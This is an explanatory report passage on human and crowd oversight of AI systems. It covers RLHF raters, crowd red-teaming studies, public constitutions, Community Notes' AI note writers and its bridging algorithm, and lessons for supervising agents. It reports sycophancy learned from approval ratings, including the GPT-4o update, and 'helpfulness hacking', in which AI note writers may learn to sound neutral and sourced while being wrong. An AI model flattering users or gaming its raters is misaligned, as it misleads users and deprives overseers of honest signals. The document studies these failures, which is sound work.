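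This matters for training because models usually write the answers that raters compare. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four replies expressed traditional values, or none put economic and physical security first. Asking a model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of more than 233,000 comparisons. Changing the prompt is easy and probably does more for minority views than recruiting another thousand raters to choose among four nearly identical replies.

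### When is disagreement a mistake?

Whether averaging raters' answers is a fault depends on why the developer asked for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be giving evidence about a fact, or about what their community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as a kind of "mini-legislature".

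Suppose a company is training the file agent from the earlier examples. If it asks raters whether a reply follows company policy, the designers can overrule the raters, and disagreement is mostly noise. If it asks whether a command deletes data, there is a right answer, and the raters should be able to read commands. If it asks whether a joke offends people in Brazil, the split in opinion is what it needs to measure, so it should keep the percentage and not just the majority's answer. If it asks how much risk to clients' data is acceptable, it needs a representative group and a fair way to settle disagreements.

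Coyne advises dividing the work along these lines instead of running everything through one process, which seems right. Companies often control quality by testing how well raters agree with one another or with the designers' own answers. This removes careless raters when the questions are about policy or fact, but it is a mistake when they are about values, because it removes people with minority views.

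### Does rewarding approval teach flattery?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic* (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily). The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update after giving more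 weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns.

The users' approval was probably genuine. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. The sycophantic replies also made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, so a developer who trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding harmful replies.

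For training to increase sycophancy, reward models have to learn a preference for replies that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

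In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured whether the answers that raters preferred were more or less validating than the ones they rejected. They used three collections of human comparisons and an AI grader that had agreed with human judges on about 92% of test items.

| Collection | Raters | Preferred answer more validating | Less validating | Gap (points) |
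|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The gaps are small on average, and they are often largest where the user was right and agreement was the correct response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally prefer flattery. But some gaps are large, such as the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. The corresponding gaps were 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The results seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

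A small preference among raters can still matter because training magnifies it. If 55 of 100 raters had preferred the reply that congratulated the user on deleting her folder, a model that initially gave both replies equally often would, after training, give the congratulation 65% of the time at a β of 3 and 88% at a β of 10. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In this example, a penalty of 0.2, equal to the gap between the two replies' scores, would keep the share at 50%. The developer would need to detect such endorsements reliably, which is difficult when a reply agrees by implication or omission.

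They also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since she may share the mistake in it. Thumbs-up ratings always come from that person. Having somebody else rate the answer is a simple precaution, but nobody has yet tested how much it helps. It would not remove every source of flattery. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points just by putting a profile of the user before the question.

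### Finding faults: the 2022 exercise

In *red-teaming*, people attack a system to find its faults before somebody else does. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early crowd version run by Anthropic. The company recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers tried to get a chatbot to say harmful things, usually over one to four turns. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4.

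The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, while models without safety training did not. The workers' choices between replies were also useful for training a reward model, because they identified which replies should score lower. These models were far weaker than today's, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. The data therefore reflect the imagination of far fewer people than took part. Among the 115 workers who answered a survey, about two-thirds had a degree, twice the share in the American population.

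A narrow group of testers is a bigger problem in red-teaming than in voting. One person is enough to establish a fault, without a majority, by showing it to the developer, so the result depends on whether anyone thinks to look. If only one tester in 200 would look for a given fault, 50 testers working independently have a 22% chance of finding it, and 324 have an 80% chance. But if one in five members of some group would look for it, ten people from that group have an 89% chance, and recruiting them is much cheaper than recruiting 300 more of the usual testers.

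### Testers who belong to the group at risk

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited testers in this way for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as less able. They each spent 45 minutes trying to make ChatGPT and other chatbots produce insults or stereotypes about people like themselves.

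Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He had the chatbot play a parent who interviews such a tutor and then mocks him on the phone to a friend. An outsider might know about this prejudice but not think to test for it with such a phone call.

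Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply between the start and the end of the task. They thought more about the stigma and felt worse about their group's standing, though their self-esteem as individuals didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted in ways that worried the researchers, for example with a pounding heart or a sense that their future might not turn out well. This happened despite unusually careful preparation. A counselling psychologist had helped design the safeguards, and the researchers had turned away seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma.

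Fourteen participants nevertheless wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others. Ganguli and colleagues had reported that their testers enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. The difference may be that those testers could choose topics they could tolerate, whereas the Korean participants had to provoke contempt directed at themselves.

The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that insiders find more faults. Participants rated their own success, and the study measured their distress only on the day. Still, it gives companies reason to be careful, because the people best placed to find a fault may be the ones it hurts most, and a tester who feels proud of the work may also be distressed by it.

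Some faults show up only when people compare outputs. A hiring program's rejection letter may look reasonable until someone compares it with the letter for an application that differs only in the university. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, only how the two outputs should relate. *Modular oversight methodology* (Kyriakou and Otterbacher, 2024) borrows this method from software testing and proposes that developers recruit a varied crowd to judge a system's behaviour. The paper doesn't show that such a crowd catches more bias than a developer's own staff would.

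### Society in the loop

Once testers have found a harmful reply, someone has to decide which replies are acceptable. For systems that affect almost everyone, Rahwan proposes putting society in the loop, which he sums up as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. Under this contract, the people affected agree on what the system should do and have ways to check that it does it.

Unlike driverless cars, an autopilot can be supervised without such a contract, because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. According to Rahwan, society has to settle two separate questions: how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and who benefits and who bears the burdens. A speed limit of zero would end road accidents, but no country wants one. Regulators look for a balance that people will accept, and they adjust it as they learn more.

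A passenger and a pedestrian can disagree about a car's goal even when they agree on all the facts, so they have to negotiate. Rahwan's contract therefore works on the timescale of legislation. It also needs auditors, who might run the car through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk onto cyclists, then keep checking it on real roads in case the software behaves differently under test.

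### Forty million choices about driverless cars

The Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan built with colleagues, is the largest attempt to collect such views. Visitors chose which of two groups a driverless car should spare when it could not stop. The scenes varied at random in features such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected visitors' choices. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports the results, which cover almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

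The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied between countries, and the preference for the young, for instance, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so the huge number of answers doesn't make them representative of any country.

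The choice of options may have mattered even more, because the website made people pick a side. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) also let people say that the car should treat both groups equally, and most of them preferred that for features such as age and gender. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in training data.

### A constitution from the public

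A model's *constitution* is a written list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers during training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to draft one. The group roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes, or about 35 votes per person.

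Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept statements that had support in both. The resulting constitution shared roughly half its content with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social group.

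This improved on a survey because the public's words went into a working model. The researchers still did much of the drafting. They wrote the opening statements, removed some contributions, merged similar ones and turned what remained into instructions a model could use. Anthropic did not promise to adopt the result in its products.

In later projects, developers still decide what to do with the crowd's input. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, the two mostly agreed, and the company chose some of the passages where they didn't and revised them. Community Alignment collects opinions on a larger scale and from balanced samples in five countries, but developers are free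 to use or ignore its data too.

### Is a survey a moral argument?

Critics can object that crowd preferences don't give a developer permission to act on them. A pedestrian who never visited the Moral Machine has not consented to a car that values her life according to other people's answers. Visitors to the site were not told about real accident risks and did not agree to be bound by the result. A majority can also be wrong. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, whatever the public might prefer.

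Rahwan considers a related worry from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued that the public cannot be well informed about every policy and should only act as a check on those who govern. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that experts cannot dictate a society's values. They can explain how a speed limit affects the number of deaths, but they have no special knowledge of how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for faster travel.

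Better methods partly address the complaint that participants know too little. In a *deliberative poll*, a representative group reads balanced briefings, discusses them and questions experts before voting. Meta and Stanford University held one on AI chatbots in 2023 with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in such a poll are better informed, but they still can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

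Coyne offers a different defence. A legislature's decision can bind people who think it mistaken, because of who made it and how. Raters might have a little of this authority if they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to be bound by their decision. The Moral Machine meets neither condition. Anthropic's experiment came close to the first but not the second. By Coyne's standard, these projects gave the developers useful evidence about public opinion but did not make the rules legitimate.

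That evidence is most valuable when it contradicts the designers, who may not have noticed they were making a choice. It is weakest as a reason to override someone's rights, because the people with the most to lose from a rule may be a small part of any sample.

### The people who do the work

All of this depends on workers whom users never see. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for an OpenAI contractor. The labels helped train a filter that protected ChatGPT's users from such material. All four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

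Some other projects have paid better. Anthropic's testers in 2022 received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, which put them at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of up to two and a half hours. Fair treatment also means warning workers beforehand, letting them stop without losing pay, and supporting them afterwards. A company that hires through a contractor may not know whether these things happen.

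Bad working conditions can also distort the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if distress changes how people rate, raters working under the same bad conditions may make the same errors, which the reward model could then learn. The argument is mathematical and uses made-up values, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Raters may also hand the task to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model. Fewer raters may cheat when they only have to choose between two answers, since that takes less effort than writing, but chatbots have become much better and easier to use since the study. If many raters paste the same question into the same chatbot, the developer gets that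 chatbot's opinion many times instead of the independent opinions of many people.

Paying crowd workers by the task discourages careful work. At 50 cents a comparison, a worker who spends two minutes on each earns $15 an hour, while one who spends six minutes checking the facts earns $5. Hourly pay would remove this penalty, but the developer would need a way to tell careful workers from slow ones. It could ask workers to explain their choices, as Zhang and colleagues did for 44% of the judgements in Community Alignment, though workers could use a chatbot to write the explanations.

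## Can a crowd supervise an AI system while it runs?

Once an AI system is running, people may need its output within hours, so a crowd can't take weeks to judge it. The best-documented attempt to have a crowd supervise AI output that quickly is Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short corrections, called notes, for posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but people still do all the rating.

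This is a crowd in the loop in the strict sense, since an AI-written note reaches ordinary readers only after the crowd has approved it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on the programme at X, argue for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They reason that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, not who drafted it, so AI can do much of the drafting without the programme losing its legitimacy.

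### From a request to a displayed note

Suppose somebody posts a six-year-old photograph of a flooded street on X and says it shows this morning's storm. Readers can press a button to request a note, or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe what happens next in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes.

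X sorts the posts that readers have questioned into four feeds for AI writers. The smallest feed gets about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note, but half of them are more than ten hours old when they arrive. The largest gets about 24,000 posts a day, which are typically about three hours old when they arrive, and a single question to Grok can put a post there. Most posts in the largest feed don't need a note, so X opens the larger feeds only to AI writers with a good record.

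Before raters see a new AI writer's work, it has to pass an entry test in which X checks its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another program predicts how helpful raters would find each note, based on whether it addresses the post's claim and keeps opinion out. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score very low. This standard is lenient, since 80% of displayed notes score above that level by definition. None of the checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 went on to submit notes for rating. Only five failed on predicted helpfulness. The rest either never finished their 50 notes or passed and then submitted nothing.

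After the entry test, X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its past success. X measures this with a hit rate, which is the number of notes displayed minus the number raters rejected, divided by the number of the writer's recent notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings. A writer with 14 notes displayed and 4 rejected out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
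|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

By the same measure, human writers average about 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to the minimum of five notes a day. Three rejections among the last five verdicts also reduce the quota to five notes a day, and eight among the last ten reduce it to two.

The most productive AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built. It filters out most posts before sending any notes to the raters. In four weeks of June 2026, it received about 683,000 posts from the largest feed. One program picked out 117,000 that seemed likely to earn a displayed note, and the writing models drafted notes for 77,000 of them. Other programs then checked for weak sources, unhelpful notes and repeats of earlier mistakes, and let through notes on only 9,000 posts. X eventually displayed a note on 946 of those posts.

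If a draft about the flood photograph passes these steps, the AI writer submits it in up to 280 characters with a link to a source, according to X's developer documentation. Volunteers see that AI wrote the note and rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In practice, X needs about five ratings to reject a note and ten to display one. Until then, the note is marked "Needs More Ratings". The Community Writer checks for new ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after three ratings if it seems unlikely to succeed.

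### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm tries to separate how helpful people find a note from how well it suits their side. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as:

**rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n**

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole programme.
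- i_u is the generosity of rater *u*, which is high for someone who finds most notes helpful.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's, each a positive or negative number. Their product raises the expected rating when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is how helpful note *n* seems once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score, and X generally displays the note if it is at least 0.40.

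The algorithm finds the viewpoint values that best fit millions of ratings, without being given anyone's political leaning. People who keep judging notes alike therefore end up with similar values. On X, these values closely follow left–right politics.

A small example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for all of them. Everyone on the plus side finds note A helpful, and everyone on the minus side finds it unhelpful. On each side, 80% find note B helpful and the rest find it unhelpful. To match note A's average ratings of 1 and 0, the algorithm must give it a viewpoint of 0.5 and a score of 0.3, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.6. If 90 of 100 raters are on the plus side, note A wins a vote by 90% to 80%, but only note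 B's score reaches 0.40.

The real calculation also penalises large values, so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. Let *k* be the number of real ratings and *r̄* their average residual, which is what remains of a rating after subtracting μ, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The score is then:

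**i_n = r̄·k / (k + 8.97)**

With an average residual of 0.8, nine ratings are just enough, because 0.8 × 9 / 17.97 is 0.401. Notes that people like less need many more:

| Average residual | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

Whether a note passes therefore depends on how many people rated it as well as how much they liked it. Oddly, a favourable rating can make a note fail. With 18 ratings and an average residual of 0.6, a note just passes, with a score of 0.400. If a nineteenth rater likes it mildly, with a residual of 0.3, and nothing else changes, the score drops to 0.397 and the note fails.

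These figures describe X's core model. X also withholds notes whose viewpoint score is too far from zero, and since November 2025 it has used a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings. A note's status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note was written.

### What AI writers have added

By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer joined a year earlier, according to Miller and colleagues. AI writers are a likely cause, but their share of the increase is unclear because the comparison covers notes by all writers and X introduced its more permissive second model over the same period.

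In June 2026, the Community Writer supplied 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. Withdrawing weak notes early accounts for part of this difference. AI and human writers also often covered different posts. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that human contributors were satisfied with the AI's note, though some may never have seen the post.

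*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, also found that AI notes did well. In the seven months to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

A field test seems at first to contradict this. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

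The AI writer was at a disadvantage because X gave it posts only after enough users had flagged them, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with an average residual of 0.55 would score 0.47 with 51 ratings and 0.39 with 22, so the same text would succeed or fail depending on when it arrived.

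Li and Bakker adjusted for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings and found that people in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and the published coefficients imply that it disappeared among raters well to the right. Second, they recalculated each note's score using only people who had rated every note on the post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, but the recalculated display rates (2.4% for AI notes and 1.9% for human notes) did not differ significantly.

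The adjusted results suggest that raters slightly preferred the AI's text. The raw results show what readers of those posts saw, and a slightly better note doesn't help them if it arrives too late. The choice of posts probably explains why the R Street Institute's raw figures show the opposite pattern. Its human notes covered posts of every kind, including many that few people would rate. On the heavily flagged posts in Li and Bakker's test, human notes succeeded twice as often as the average human note in the R Street figures.

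In both studies, raters were more likely to object that AI notes were unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

### Too few ratings, too late

Laprevotte reports that X displays about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that health posts had a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for the first verdict, and that 87.9% of health notes never got a verdict. Its data end in August 2025, just before AI writers joined.

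*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while notes attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

AI has sped up the writing of notes but not the judging of them. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on the same post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later withdrew. But in the R Street Institute's data, the median wait between a note and its verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

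Many notes never get enough ratings. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. Laprevotte rebuilt X's core model and looked at about 530,000 undecided notes that failed only on their score. A third of them had a high enough average residual but too few ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, so waiting often doesn't help.

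Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that a small minority of raters also cast most of the ratings. The shortage of raters affects smaller language communities most. X displayed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the lower rate seems to reflect a lack of raters rather than lower-quality notes.

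### What raters miss

A note can get plenty of ratings and still be poor. Wu and colleagues took 634 health notes that the crowd had rated helpful and had AI judges check them in three stages. The source was relevant in 89% of the notes, and 75% also represented it faithfully. Only 73% also passed the final stage, which tested whether the note helped the reader. One failed note answered a false claim about Covid vaccines by citing a page on heart disease that did not mention vaccines.

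Wu and colleagues' results suggest that raters overlook bad citations. Two human experts examined 89 of the notes and agreed on how each had misused its source. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy, but they did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same note, so good style may not be why raters overlook bad citations. A note with a bad citation can also still be true. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

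The problem could get worse as developers train AI writers on raters' verdicts. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer learns to produce notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, much as training on thumbs-up ratings can teach flattery. The Community Writer now uses a version of Grok trained on what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues measured how many of its notes X displayed, how many people saw them and how many ratings they used, but not how many of the notes were accurate.

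Raters are also partisan, and Laprevotte cites evidence that they disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. The bridging algorithm can allow for this along the one axis of disagreement it has learned, but people may divide along others too. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the core model to 213 million ratings, giving each rater and each note a position on two axes. The first axis matched the political left-right divide, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

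Their second axis helps explain why X didn't display some notes that barely divided left from right. Among such notes with many ratings, X displayed 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second axis and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. A one-axis model records the furthest notes as slightly unpopular and doesn't capture that one group of raters found them helpful. That doesn't mean X should have displayed them, because a note that appeals only to people who trust institutions has not bridged the divide over trust, and these notes also scored low in the two-axis model.

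X's rules for contributors may also discourage disagreement. Since September 2022, people have had to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with X's eventual verdicts often enough. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the minority side's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that its members' viewpoints moved towards the centre. If people rate by guessing the verdict, they lose the independence that makes a large group's judgement useful. However, according to the R Street Institute, X also renamed the programme and began showing notes directly under posts in November 2022. Those changes could have affected who took part and how they rated, so the new rule may not explain the whole shift.

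### Coordinated suppression and promotion

A note needs support from both sides, so a coordinated group can block a note more easily than it can get one displayed. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. He also cites research showing that accounts can promote notes by faking agreement across the political divide.

In Laprevotte's own tests, one established account could suppress about 24% of the notes it targeted under the current system, while five accounts could promote about 4% of theirs. These figures show what a determined group might achieve, not how often anyone does this on X. They still point to a risk when raters are scarce, because a few hostile ratings affect a note with 12 ratings much more than one with 200.

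### Do the proposed remedies work?

The R Street Institute suggests directing raters' attention to writers with a good record. It counted 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings and estimated that X would display about 6,200 of them if enough people rated them, because 88.8% of AI notes with a verdict had succeeded. This estimate looks far too high, since the 88.8% leaves out notes that X had blocked because their support came mainly from one side. The R Street Institute's totals imply about 15,500 such notes. If they count as failures, only 26% of adequately rated AI notes succeeded, and X would display about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes.

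Laprevotte would instead lower the number of ratings that a good note needs. His rule compares a note with X's past decisions on eight measures, including the support and opposition from each political side and the number of raters on each. To be displayed, a note would need a minimum amount of support, and its evidence would have to be at least as strong on every measure as the evidence for five notes X had already displayed. Its evidence also could not be weaker on every measure than that for a note X had rejected. The note would have to pass all these tests even if it received an additional, strongly hostile rating.

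When Laprevotte replayed X's data on 857,256 notes, his rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had displayed. It reached the notes that both systems approved a median of 0.9 hours earlier. X sometimes asks people to rate notes at random, and 85.8% of those ratings were favourable for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for the notes X displayed. But about a third of the notes that the rule approved before X locked their status would have failed it by then. The rule also makes one kind of manipulation harder and the other easier:

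| Coordinated action | Current system | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| One account suppresses a targeted note | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Five accounts promote a targeted note | 4.0% | 17.7% |

A replay can't show how raters would have reacted to seeing those notes earlier, so X would have to test the rule on the live platform to find out.

Since February 2026, X has let raters suggest changes to some AI-drafted notes, and Grok then revises the drafts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes. The notes' scores improved with feedback, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful. But X displayed only 1.8% of the collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

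The comparison may be unfair to the revised text. Each revision counts as a new note with no ratings, so its ratings must again outweigh the nine imaginary zeros, and only 41% of people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Most of the posts had no other notes, perhaps because they were harder to correct. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next. That would save effort, but X would need to decide when a revision had changed so much that the old ratings no longer applied.

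AI could also check notes before people rate them. Wu and colleagues propose testing relevance and faithfulness to the source first, so that a fluent note with a bad citation is rejected before its helpfulness is judged. They also had OpenAI's o3 model research and write notes. On posts where the crowd had liked the human note, 92% of o3's notes passed all three stages, compared with 73% of the human ones. AI judges may miss the same errors as AI writers, so the study's human comparison is a useful check. Three people compared pairs of notes, and their combined votes favoured o3's in 87 of 100 pairs. In half of those pairs, though, the human note was one that raters had already rejected.

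Li and colleagues suggest having one AI system argue against a note while another defends it, and letting human raters judge. This might expose a bad citation that raters now overlook. It would also give each rater more to read, which is a serious drawback when ratings are already scarce.

Other proposals change how X treats raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues would stop rewarding agreement with the final verdict and give more weight to people whose ratings are consistent after allowing for their generosity and viewpoint. People who regularly disagree with the majority could then keep their influence. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's, and Andreou and Sirivianos's second axis also improved prediction. But better predictions don't guarantee more accurate notes, and neither team tested its method on the live platform. Coordinated accounts that behave predictably might also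 appear consistent.

### What carries over to agents

Community Notes are unusually easy for a crowd to supervise because they are short and public, and anyone can open the source. A note has no effect until it is approved, although the misleading post keeps spreading in the meantime, and X can remove a bad note until it locks the note's status. An AI agent's actions may have none of these advantages.

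Strangers could not have judged the command that deleted PocketOS's database without learning a lot about the company's systems, and sharing that information might have breached confidentiality. A company could ask its own engineers instead, but they would probably make some of the same mistakes as each other.

The crowd would also be too slow. Notes that get a verdict typically wait about six hours for it. If each command waited that long, the agent would be idle for most of the day. If commands ran without waiting and the crowd could only interrupt the agent, the interruption would come hours too late.

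Paying enough people to avoid the queue would be expensive. The R Street Institute assumes that each rating takes a minute and a half. At ten ratings per command, an agent that proposed 1,000 commands a week would use 250 hours of raters' time, more than six full-time jobs.

The bridging algorithm's bias towards blocking becomes an advantage for irreversible actions. Wrongly blocking a deletion usually only delays it, whereas a false post stays uncorrected when a group wrongly suppresses a note. Laprevotte's rule would be a bad model for approving irreversible actions because it makes approval easier to manipulate.

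Agreement between left and right is good evidence that a correction to a political claim is fair, but very weak evidence that a command is safe. Bridging, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, could be useful when an agent's decisions are public and people dispute the values behind them, such as which complaints about a forum post to uphold. For technical actions, a company might look for agreement between the engineers who want a job finished and those who would have to restore the data if it went wrong.

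X's entry test and quota are easier to adapt than its voting. An agent could begin with trial tasks that people review, and its daily quota could then rise as its record improves and fall after several bad results. The quota limits how many mistakes the agent can make but not how serious each one is. Correctly tidying 500 folders is little evidence of how an agent will treat the folder that holds the tax records. The company would still need to withhold permission for destructive actions.

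A crowd could also make some decisions in advance. Li and colleagues propose reusing a note that raters have approved when a similar claim appears in another post. People could likewise approve a class of action, such as deleting temporary files older than 30 days, and a program could apply their decision instantly. The difficulty is recognising a case that only looks similar. AI writers on X still mistake jokes for factual claims, and an agent could just as easily delete a folder called "temp" that holds somebody's only copy of a contract.

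## How should designers choose among the three approaches?

A company could protect that contract by denying the agent permission to delete anything, by having an employee approve each deletion, or by asking several colleagues to agree on which kinds of file it may delete. Error rates and costs help designers choose between these options, as do facts about the people involved, such as whose contract it is and who would have to explain its loss.

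### Twelve considerations

| Consideration | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|
| *Technical* | |
| Time available | If harm takes seconds, only built-in limits and automatic checks are fast enough. A person needs minutes, and a crowd needs hours or weeks. |
| Reversibility | If people can undo an action cheaply, they can review it afterwards. If they can't, the agent should lack the permission or need approval. |
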